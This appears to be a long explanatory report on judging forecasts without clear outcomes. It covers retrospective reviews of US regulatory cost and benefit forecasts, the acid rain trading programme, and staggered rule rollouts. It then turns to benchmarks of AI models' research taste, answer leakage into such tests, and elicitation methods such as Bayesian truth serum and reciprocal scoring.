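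Reviewers get a better baseline if they can find a similar group that the rule didn't cover. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) describes several examples. One study tested a rule meant to keep a type of salmonella out of eggs. It compared illnesses from that type with illnesses from other types, which are common in poultry but not in eggs, and could not rule out that the rule had no effect. Another study compared paper mills that had to meet new pollution limits with mills that didn't. The government had predicted that the limits would reduce both chloroform emissions and airborne particles. Chloroform emissions fell by almost exactly the predicted amount, but airborne particles did not fall significantly.

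### How accurate the forecasts were

The published version of the 1999 paper, by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), compared cost forecasts with later estimates for 28 rules. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. But for rules from OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), forecasts of cost per unit of pollution removed were often accurate, and they were too high about as often as too low. Agencies had often expected a rule to remove more pollution than it did, which made their forecasts of total cost too high and suggests that they also overestimated the benefits.

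Rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, were an exception. The 1999 draft covered 25 rules, including eight of this kind, and regulators had overestimated the unit cost of seven of those eight. Firms that can choose how to comply often find a cheaper method than the regulator expected.

OMB examined 47 rules issued between 1975 and 1996 and paid more attention to benefits. Like Harrington's team, it counted a forecast within about 25 percent of the later estimate as accurate. Agencies had overestimated benefits for 19 rules and underestimated them for two. Their errors on cost were more balanced, with 16 forecasts too high and 12 too low. Morgenstern's more recent review covers 34 comparisons from 24 rules and programmes.

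| Review | Forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | Total cost | 14 | 11 accurate or unclear | 3 |
| OMB | Cost | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| OMB | Benefits | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Morgenstern | Cost | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Morgenstern | Benefits or effectiveness | 10 | 6 | 6 |

These counts are less reliable than they look. Twelve of the 18 accurate benefit forecasts in OMB's review were for pesticide bans, which OMB counted as accurate by definition because a ban removes the pesticide. The review found slightly more cost overestimates than underestimates, entirely because of energy standards for appliances. Nine of the ten cost overestimates Morgenstern found come from two programmes, one for appliances and one for water treatment. Reviewers can also classify the same rule differently. Steelmakers spent far less than OSHA had expected on protecting workers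 at coke ovens, mainly because many didn't fully comply. Harrington's team counted OSHA's forecast as an overestimate of total cost, but OMB counted it as an underestimate because the equipment OSHA wanted had proved unworkable.

CPR, an organisation that criticised a draft of OMB's report, said there was considerable evidence that agencies routinely overestimate costs. OMB replied that most of this evidence came from reviews of studies it had already included, and that some concerned forecasts by industry. Companies that oppose a rule have a reason to forecast high costs, so their errors are weak evidence of errors in the government's forecasts.

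EPA studied five of its own rules in detail, in four case studies on paper mills, arsenic in drinking water, locomotives and a pesticide used on strawberries (Kopits, McGartland and colleagues, *Retrospective cost analyses of EPA regulations*). *Ex Ante and Ex Post Cost Estimates of the Cluster Rule* found that EPA had overestimated the capital cost of one of the two paper mill rules by 30 to 100 percent. It had overestimated the annual costs of the other by 200 percent or more, mainly because a flexible compliance option meant that fewer mills had to install equipment. But EPA (2014) concluded that the four studies were not enough to support broad conclusions about its forecasts. In several of them, the researchers had trouble separating what firms spent to comply from other investments they made at the same time.

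Cost forecasts tend to be too high partly because analysts have to show that firms can comply using existing technology. In 1986, for example, nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, but within a few years it had replaced an ozone-destroying coolant in most new American car air conditioners. Agencies also soften rules late in the process and don't always update the forecast. Other forecasts are too low. EPA's renewable fuel rule required advanced biofuels that companies were slow to develop, and in 2013 the price of compliance credits exceeded EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400 percent. Speculation may have raised the price, but even average prices were well above the forecast.

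An agency can make a large error in estimating a regulation's effects and still make the right choice. The government overestimated how many lives air bags would save by a factor of about 2.5 for the driver's side and 4 for the passenger's, but a later analysis still found them a relatively good investment.

### Why so few rules have been checked

OMB's 47 rules were less than a tenth of the major rules issued in the period. In an opinion article critical of EPA, Knappenberger quotes a 1999 report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. GAO found later studies for only five of the 101 economically significant rules EPA had issued since 1981.

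Lack of data is a large part of the problem. Firms treat their costs as confidential, and government agencies need approval under a paperwork law before surveying them. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* lists the main barriers as the lack of data on individual plants and the difficulty of building a credible baseline. Agencies also have little reason to try, since a review takes staff time and may embarrass them.

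The rules that get checked may be unusual. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 draft used economic incentives, although such rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation. Permit prices make the costs of these rules easier to measure, and the economists who do most of the studies are particularly interested in such rules. Morgenstern's project tried to avoid this bias by examining whole classes of rules, but gaps in the data made that impossible, so it chose most of its cases through competitions between research proposals.

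### The acid rain programme

The American programme to reduce acid rain is one of the most closely studied regulations, and reviewers still disagree about how accurate the forecasts were. In 1990 Congress limited the sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit. The government gave plants permits, called allowances, each covering one ton of emissions. A plant that cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one with higher costs. The limit applied to the 263 most polluting generating units from 1995 and to about 3,200 units from 2000.

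Emissions from power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal plants generated 25 percent more electricity. Before the programme began, some in the industry had predicted costs of up to $1,500 a ton. By early 1999 an allowance cost about $150. These two figures are not directly comparable, because one is an industry forecast of cost and the other is a market price, but people often cite the gap between them to show that regulation is cheaper than anyone expects.

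OMB rated the government's cost forecast for the first phase as accurate. For the second phase, Morgenstern reports that the government underestimated the cost because it modeled every plant as choosing the cheapest way to comply. Almost a quarter of the generating units did not, partly because of state politics.

Rail deregulation partly explains the low cost. Between 1976 and 1980, Congress freed rail companies to set their own rates. The average cost of moving low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power plants in the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. This led many plants to begin switching to this coal before the programme started. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) attributes about a third of the emissions cuts in the early years to the rail reform and two-thirds to the programme. A reviewer who used 1990 emissions as the baseline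 would have credited the programme with all of the cuts.

The programme also encouraged some of the savings. Engineers found that some older boilers could burn a mixture with 40 percent low-sulphur coal, instead of the 5 percent they had assumed. Estimates of the trading system's savings over ordinary regulation range from 15 to 90 percent. They vary so much partly because researchers compared trading with different hypothetical regulations, such as making every plant install the same equipment or setting a uniform emissions rate.

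The benefits were a greater surprise. Congress wanted to protect forests and lakes, and some studies at the time predicted that the benefits would roughly equal the costs. Lakes and forests have recovered more slowly than expected. But sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles, and in the following decade researchers found much stronger evidence that breathing them kills people. Later estimates put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, more than 95 percent of them in health, and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Even if we take the lowest benefit and the highest cost, and assume that cheap coal would have produced a third of the benefit anyway, the programme's benefits were about 20 times its costs.

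Schmalensee and Stavins say the government did "the right thing for the wrong reason". The programme was a close call on the forecasts available in 1990, and its supporters didn't know about most of the benefit. The result is therefore poor evidence of how good the original decision was. A legislator who voted against the programme might have reasoned as well as one who voted for it.

A successful programme can also have a harmful part. The study of the second phase estimated that in 2002 trading caused several billion dollars more damage to health than holding each plant to its own allocation would have. Allowances had moved from plants in the west to plants in the east, where more people live downwind. The estimate covers only that year, so trading may have done better or worse in others.

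### Review laws in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Governments have tried to make reviews routine. Since 1980, US agencies have had to plan periodic reviews of rules that significantly affect small businesses, but the law doesn't require them to check the original forecasts. In 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to plan reviews of their existing rules more generally. EPA's *Final Plan for Periodic Retrospective Reviews of Existing Regulations* (2014) shows how an agency can follow such an order without measuring much. Its progress report lists rules that EPA was revising and the savings it expected from the changes. Those savings are new forecasts, so readers can't use them to check whether the old ones were right.

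A 2015 British law requires ministers who regulate business through secondary legislation to commit to a review within five years or explain why one would be inappropriate. Under its "evaluate first" principle, the European Commission should evaluate an existing law before proposing to revise it. British reviews are due by a fixed date, so they should cover even rules that nobody is complaining about. The Commission's evaluations are done when someone can use them, but laws that nobody plans to revise may not be evaluated. Officials who have already decided what they want to change may also look for evidence that supports the change.

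The argument for letting agencies review their own rules is that they have the data and understand the subject. The US road safety agency is the best example. It did most of the reviews of its rules in OMB's sample and published some unflattering results. For instance, it found that the extra brake light it had required in the rear windows of cars cost twice as much as forecast and had only an eighth of the forecast benefit. OMB rated the agency's forecasts the most accurate of any agency's, although the agency had some influence over that rating because it checked its own forecasts.

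Critics say few agencies will look hard for their own mistakes. One of OMB's reviewers suggested that outside advisory committees, perhaps convened by the National Academies, could supervise agencies' reviews. Outsiders have biases too, and academics may prefer to study rules likely to produce a publishable result. GiveWell's experience with chlorine dispensers suggests that independent data can matter more than an independent reviewer. An agency could publish the data for its supporters and critics to analyse.

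### Whether expiry dates force honest reviews

A stricter approach is to let a rule expire unless the agency renews it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered several energy and environmental agencies to add expiry dates to many of their regulations, generally one year away for existing rules and at most five years for new ones. Agencies can extend the dates after seeking public comment. An earlier order, in January 2025, required agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. That order limits costs, so an agency can comply by repealing a rule whose benefits far exceed its costs.

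Supporters of expiry dates argue that agencies ignore ordinary review requirements because nothing happens if they do. An expiry date gives an agency a strong reason to review a rule it wants to keep, but also a reason to defend it. An agency that dislikes a rule can let it lapse without reviewing it. If thousands of rules expire at about the same time, most reviews will probably be superficial. In 2021 the US health department adopted a plan under which most of its regulations would have expired unless it reviewed them on time, but it withdrew the plan in 2022, before anyone could see how well it worked.

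Reviewers also have to judge separately whether a rule was a good idea and whether to keep it. Suppose a rule makes firms spend $100 million on equipment that lasts ten years, plus $5 million a year to run it. The benefits are $12 million a year. Over ten years the rule costs $150 million and brings $120 million in benefits, so the agency should not have adopted it. After five years, however, the firms have already bought the equipment. Repealing the rule then would save them $25 million over the remaining five years but lose $60 million in benefits, so the agency should keep it.

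Some rules can adjust without expiring. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) recommends giving firms flexibility in how they comply and notes that some rules have escape hatches if costs turn out much higher than expected. The law behind the acid rain programme did not let EPA tighten the limit, even though daily allowance prices showed how cheap it was to cut emissions and the health evidence grew stronger. EPA tried to tighten it through a separate rule, which a court struck down in 2008. The rule that later replaced it restricted trading between states, and by 2012 an allowance sold for 56 cents.

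### Staggered starts and pilots

An agency can make a rule much easier to judge if it plans the evaluation before the rule takes effect. Morgenstern supports proposals that agencies specify in advance which results they will measure, where the data will come from, what the comparison group will be and how large a sample they need.

Starting a regulation at different times in different places provides a comparison group. Suppose a safety rule begins in 25 randomly chosen states in 2027 and in the other 25 in 2029. By the end of 2028, injuries have fallen from 100 to 80 per 10,000 workers in the first group and from 100 to 90 in the second. In a before-and-after comparison of the first group, the rule would appear to prevent 20 injuries per 10,000 workers, but injuries fell by 10 in the second group without it, so the better estimate is 10. If injuries in the second group fall faster after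 the rule begins there in 2029, that will support the estimate.

Choosing the order at random matters for the same reason as in a grant lottery. The acid rain programme started in stages, but the dirtiest plants went first. These plants differed from the later ones in ways that could affect how fast their emissions fell, so the later group was a poor baseline.

The two groups can also affect each other. If customers switch to factories in states where the rule hasn't started, pollution there will rise and the rule will seem more effective than it is. If factories in those states prepare early, it will seem less effective. A two-year gap also can't reveal benefits that take ten years to appear, such as fewer cancers. A pilot in a few places has similar limits, and if only willing firms take part, it may overstate how well the rule would work elsewhere.

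The strongest objection is that people in the second group have to wait for protection. If a rule would prevent 200 deaths a year across the country, delaying it for two years in half the country would lead to about 200 more deaths. That would be hard to defend when the evidence for the rule is already strong. But agencies often phase in rules because firms need time to buy equipment or there aren't enough inspectors. In those cases, choosing the order by lottery wouldn't lengthen the average delay, and the agency would learn much more about whether the rule worked.

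## Tests of AI judgment about research directions

A language model can judge hundreds of research proposals in an afternoon, so it could quickly build a long track record if someone could tell which of its judgments were right. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found no evidence in early 2026 that any of four leading AI companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas or budgets. Researchers have nonetheless begun to test models for research taste, meaning skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results.

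Each test needs a ground truth, meaning the answer it counts as correct. Some researchers use experts' opinions or the results of experiments. Others use what a field went on to study, where a paper was published or how often it was cited. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Agreement with safety researchers

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks on a safety system that its designers haven't thought to test for. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

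Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement was 49 percent afterwards, so discussion alone didn't help. When a researcher had strong confidence in the judgment, agreement was 59 percent before discussion and 68 percent after it. The 68 percent comes from only 65 comparisons and was the highest of six combinations of confidence and discussion, so luck may have contributed. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would agree on these pairs 77 percent of the time.

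Recordings of the discussions suggest that talking can fix only some disagreements. In 17 percent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 23 percent, the two had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on future AI systems. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the pairs, give or take about 10 points. The others scored 41 percent or higher, and none was clearly better than chance. Part of the gap between models and people may come from how Baig and colleagues presented the proposals. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter right of the 18 in which both answered the same question. On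 those 18, models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they had been told not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

A model that scored 77 percent would predict these researchers' clear preferences about as well as their colleagues do, and could save them time by screening proposals. But that score wouldn't show that the model has good judgment, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. If the ten researchers share a mistaken belief about what works, a model with better judgment would score lower for disagreeing with them. The filters also removed the close calls, which are the cases where a research leader would most want advice.

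### Choosing experiments on a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores models on results instead of opinions. It has eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test decides which experiments to run and describes them in words. A separate AI agent, the same one for every participant, writes the code, runs it and reports back, so the participant's programming skill doesn't affect the score. At least two human experts tried each problem with the same agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one advanced chip, and their best attempt became the standard for that problem.

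The main measure is how much computing time a participant needs to reach a given score. If the expert uses all 40 hours and a model passes the expert's final score after 20, the model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. If the model finishes behind the expert, the multiplier is based on how soon the expert reached the model's final score. OpenAI's older model o1 got a multiplier of 0.07, which means the expert typically needed about 3 hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

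Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match an expert's 40. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight problems and models' multipliers often differ enormously between them. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the measure used. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the expert's, regardless of speed, have doubled only about every 15 months.

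Jaffe and Sherburn warn that they chose problems with unusually quick and reliable feedback. Scoring a solution typically takes less than 10 minutes, whereas most researchers have to invent their own measure of progress. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the lower figure probably understates the model's performance because the experts used for comparison could see their scores.

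This could be skill at optimisation rather than taste, and Jaffe and Sherburn's own analysis gives that view some support. They had a model classify 540 solutions submitted by AI models, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. But the experts' solutions contained no inventions either, and 72 percent of them also combined known methods. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to match good researchers at a large part of their ordinary work, on problems that someone else has chosen. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best human participants were still better at judging whether an improvement was real. They measured how much results varied by chance and ignored smaller improvements, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

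### Running the experiments that came last

Kanke tested whether AI agents can tell beforehand which of their own ideas are worth trying. He gave six models seven recent papers on language technology. Each model, working alone or as a team, proposed five small experiments per paper, estimated each experiment's chance of passing a threshold the model had set, and ranked them. A separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. Funders almost never learn what their rejected projects would have produced, so this is a rare chance to compare a choice with its alternatives.

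Two AI judges first checked whether each idea was new, and three other AI auditors then rated each completed experiment for soundness and value. By these ratings, 194 of the experiments were sound, valuable and new. The agents were much worse at choosing among their ideas. Their top choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a random pick, but taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. The agents' ranking was better by 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8 points worse to 15 points better.

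The forecasts contained some information. On a scale where 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25, the agents scored 0.192, while forecasts based only on how often other experiments had passed scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments.

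All the ratings came from AI models, and the auditors knew how each experiment had turned out before they rated its value. They gave higher ranks to sound experiments that had passed their threshold. Kanke attributes this mostly to clearer evidence, but outcome bias could also explain some of it.

These results look worse for AI than Jaffe and Sherburn's, although both tests included Opus 5.5. One likely reason is that a model in TasteVal gets the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so it can recover from a bad choice within hours, whereas Kanke's agents had to rank all five in advance. A funder choosing among five-year grants is more like Kanke's agents.

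### Predicting which of two ideas will work

Other researchers test predictions against already published results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI papers and asked models which method had done better on a set of standard tests. Models such as o3 did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could search older papers got 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs right.

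Twenty-five experts also judged 45 harder pairs, with five experts voting on each pair. The majority was right on 22 (48.9 percent) and the AI system on 29 (64.4 percent). Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raised the human score to 60 percent, but nobody could have identified those experts beforehand. The sample is small, but it suggests that experienced researchers are poor at this task, which is a reason to be cautious about treating their opinions of proposals as the truth.

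Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on results from public leaderboards. It reached 77.1 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. However, the ideas used for training and testing came from the same years, so the model could have learned which kinds of method were winning at the time. On newer comparisons from other areas, such as speech synthesis, the same model scored 46 percent, about the same as GPT-5. (Both studies count an answer as correct only if the model gives it again when the two ideas swap places, so a model that guessed afresh each time would score 25 percent.)

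A model that scored well on such a test would help a laboratory decide which of two methods to try first, but the laboratory would still have to decide whether the problem was worth working on. The tests also can't show how well a model would judge ideas that nobody pursued, because almost every idea in the data had seemed promising enough for someone to try. Studies of funded grants have the same limitation.

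### What happened when researchers carried out AI ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether research ideas that get good reviews still get them after being carried out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an idea from a human expert or one from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

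| Average overall score (out of 10) | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas (19) | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas (24) | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers had preferred the AI ideas on paper, but the scores of those ideas fell by about 2 points once somebody had tried them, while the scores of the human ideas fell by 0.6. This difference was statistically significant, which shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas compared with the human ones. The human ideas scored higher in the end, but their lead was not significant when each idea was counted once, so the study doesn't establish that the AI ideas were worse. Si and colleagues found only a weak correlation between most of the scores before and after the work.

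Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and a newer one might propose ideas that hold up better. The finding about reviewers is more lasting, because the misleading first scores came from people. A test like TASTE, which rewards a model for agreeing with experts about untried proposals, could teach it to recognise ideas that look good to experts, whether or not they would work.

Wen and colleagues tested their prediction system on 33 comparisons, each between an existing method and a new idea from an earlier collection. It got 21 right, or 63.6 percent. Nobody had published these results, so the system couldn't have read them, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time.

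### Matching what a field did next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026, which they used as the ground truth.

One comparison covers the earlier work each document cites. Another covers ideas, which the team broke into five parts, including the problem, the proposed approach and the research plan. A language model checked how many parts of each 2026 paper also appeared in a similar proposal, and rarer matches counted for more. The team scored the 2026 papers against one another to set a human baseline. On average, the AI agents reached about 26 percent of that baseline for citations and 18 percent for ideas.

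The human level is low. In research on machine learning systems, human papers scored 13.6 percent for matching one another's ideas, so 18 percent of the human level would be a score of about 2.4 percent. Human papers also had many more chances to match, since there were thousands of them and usually only 300 proposals from each group of agents. But when the team increased the number of proposals by up to 17 times, the scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level. The agents found the problems people were working on much more often than the approaches people took.

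A model can match a field's choices without having good judgment. While most Alzheimer's money went to the beta-amyloid hypothesis, a model that proposed more beta-amyloid studies would have scored well, whether or not they were the best use of the money. The 1958 method for making graphite oxide would have scored badly against the chemistry of the next few years. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, object that scoring an idea against a later paper rewards a model for finding the one path that research happened to take. In their own test, each proposal must state in advance what result would prove it wrong. This makes proposals easier to check, but an easily checked proposal may still not be worth the effort.

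To address the worry about originality, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to rate 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers from 0 to 100 without knowing which were which. The papers scored 49 overall and the proposals 39. The gap was only 4 points for presentation but 20 for expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper had a lower expected success (47) than those that matched one (54), which suggests that most were weaker ideas rather than opportunities the field had missed.

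This is reasonable evidence about the average unmatched proposal, but a funder may be looking for the rare exceptional one, and 48 unmatched proposals are too few to find it. The reviewers also guessed that AI had written 86 percent of the proposals, so any prejudice against AI work could have lowered the proposals' scores. The papers also had an advantage because they reported completed work, while nobody had tried the proposals.

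The review also suggests that matching human ideas may be a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but got by far the lowest ratings from reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched fewer ideas than most, but its proposals came closest to the papers in overall rating.

### Learning from journals and citations

Models can learn from millions of past judgments by editors and readers. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict the prestige of the journal that published a study. They reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its research question and theory but no methods, results or names. They sorted the journals into four tiers, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

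On 120 pitches in management research, the best trained model was right on 59.2 percent, while eleven leading models without this training averaged 31.1 percent. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members also rated pitches, and their majority vote was right on 41.6 percent of the 89 pitches where it wasn't tied. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the editors, because only about three people rated each pitch, while the model had learned from 4,479 examples labelled the same way. In psychology, the best model was right on 85.5 percent.

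A high score means a model has learned what prestigious journals tend to publish. That might help an author decide where to submit, but a funder who relied on it would copy editors' preferences, including any prejudice against unusual work. Those preferences also change. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 percent on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3 percent for the same model trained on newer articles. The version trained on older articles rated too many pitches as exceptional, probably because top journals had become harder to get into.

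In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations instead. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations than the other, and trained a model called Scientific Judge to pick the more cited one from the titles, abstracts and dates. It was right 82.7 percent of the time, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6 percent. Matching by field and date prevents a model from scoring well just by choosing older papers or papers from more crowded fields. The model still learns the weaknesses of citations as a proxy, such as the slow recognition of novel papers.

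### How answers leak into tests about the past

A model tested on published research may have seen the results in training, as may a model judging an old grant. Suppose it has memorized the results for 40 percent of the pairs in a test and guesses at random on the rest. It will score 70 percent (40 plus half of the remaining 60) and look like a skilled forecaster, but it will score only 50 percent on ideas that nobody has tried yet.

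A model asked to judge past research may already have information about how it turned out, which researchers call leakage. The model may remember the paper or, if it can search the web, find the answer there. The description of the research may also hint at the answer, because whoever wrote it knew which method had won. Even a model that has never seen the paper may know which topics became popular afterwards. For example, a model that knows language models took over AI research can pick out the important papers of 2017 without any foresight.

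Several teams used a cut-off date to guard against models having already seen the test material. In every pair in Wen and colleagues' test set, at least one idea appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, and their system could search only earlier papers. Gong and colleagues used only articles published after June 2025, but say they can't rule out that the leading commercial models had seen some of them. This hardly affects their conclusion, because those models scored close to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn instead wrote new problems and keep them secret.

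Comparing a model's scores on papers from before and after a cut-off date can reveal leakage. The main version of Scientific Judge didn't lose accuracy on papers from 2025, after the period its training pairs covered, scoring 83.1 percent. But a version that Tong and colleagues built on Qwen2.5, a model released in 2024, fell from 81.5 to 73.9 percent. Qwen2.5 can't have read any papers from 2025, so the higher score on earlier papers may partly reflect memory. The score may also have fallen because the model was less familiar with topics popular in 2025.

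In IdeaTaste, leakage of the test papers into training data doesn't seem to have helped. The two models trained before 2026 reached about 26 percent of the human level on ideas, while the four that might have seen the 2026 papers reached about 14 percent. The groups differ in other ways, so this comparison can't rule out a small effect, but memory of the papers wasn't enough to produce high scores.

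### Which part of strategic judgment each test covers

| Study | Ground truth | Judgment it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Safety researchers' preferences | Choosing between proposals that experts see as clearly unequal |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Scores on problems with quick feedback | Choosing the next experiment on a given problem |
| Kanke | Results of small experiments and AI auditors' ratings | Forecasting and ranking one's own experiments |
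| Wen and colleagues; Mule and colleagues | Published test results | Predicting which of two methods performs better |
| Si and colleagues | Expert reviews of finished projects | Proposing ideas that hold up when someone tries them |
| Zhong and colleagues | Papers from the following year | Anticipating what a field will work on |
| Gong and colleagues | Prestige of the journal | Anticipating editors' decisions |
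| Tong and colleagues | Citations | Anticipating other researchers' attention |

The tests with the firmest ground truth cover the smallest decisions. Whether one method beats another on a standard benchmark is close to a fact, but the answer affects only days or weeks of work. TASTE and IdeaTaste come closer to testing judgment about which problems deserve attention, but they have to rely on opinion or on what the field happened to do.

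*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) avoids the problem by offering models two plausible next steps in the same project and describing which kinds they prefer, without grading the models. A research leader who learns from such a profile that a model usually favours safe extensions of earlier work, for example, could allow for that when asking its opinion.

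Anthropic's interpretability team might do well to choose a model with a high TasteVal score to run experiments on a new monitoring tool, since someone has already decided what the tool is for and can measure whether it works. The score would be much weaker evidence that the model could judge whether the team should have moved researchers from trying to explain models fully to working on such tools. That decision also depended on how soon dangerous models would arrive, what other teams would do and how much a full explanation would be worth, and none of these tests measures how well a model weighs such factors against one another.

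## Scoring advice when no outcome arrives

AI systems do have a record on questions that resolve. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares AI bots with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion about the best models in July 2026, using a test that compares them with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

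Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that forecasters can only be ranked against one another, because a perfect score is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. But ranking them still requires outcomes. If no outcome will ever arrive, a judgment can only be compared with other people's judgments, and economists have designed several ways to do that.

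### Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a method called Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose a foundation asks 100 researchers whether to back a neglected theory of a disease, and also asks them to predict what share will give each answer. Forty say yes, but the geometric mean of the group's predictions for yes is 25 percent. Each yes earns log(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or log 1.6, which is about 0.47. If the geometric mean for no is 75 percent, each no earns log(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or about −0.22. A second score penalises inaccurate predictions of these shares. A researcher who predicted 25 percent yes and 75 percent no would lose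 about 0.05.

The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A researcher who likes the theory will expect more support for it than a sceptic does, and so will expect the average prediction of support to be too low. That researcher therefore expects to score higher by saying yes. For the same reason, a sceptic expects to score higher by saying no. With enough participants, each person does best by answering honestly if everyone else does.

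*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) tested the truth serum on 3,854 people who flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. Without the truth serum, 43 percent of the reported flips were tails. When the researchers promised a 50-cent bonus to the third of participants with the best scores, the figure rose to 47 percent, which removed more than half of the apparent cheating. But the researchers didn't explain how the scoring worked, and told participants only that an algorithm could detect honesty. In a similar experiment with dice, people who could see the score for each answer were not significantly more honest than people who had only heard about the algorithm. Most of the improvement may have come from people believing that lies could be detected.

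Honesty is also only part of what a funder needs from an adviser, because all 100 researchers could report their true opinions and still be wrong about the theory.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) extends the same comparison to picking the right answer. Suppose 65 percent of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average people predicted that 75 percent would. The answer "no" is more popular than expected, and it is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also know that many others will get it wrong. According to MIT, choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices.

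Each of those questions had an answer that somebody could look up. The method could help a foundation if a few specialists know of a flaw in a theory and their colleagues have missed it. If nobody knows whether the theory is right, the method has no informed minority to find.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simpler method for policy questions. People with good forecasting records are divided into two separate teams, and each forecaster is paid according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to be hard-working and well informed should do best by trying to find the true answer.

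Forecasters could also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Serious modelling would give 500 million, and a quick web search 100 million. If all three give the web-search figure, each wins the prize and none can gain by doing more work. Karger and colleagues suggest including at least one person who everybody knows will make the effort, so that the others have to make the same effort to match that person's answer.

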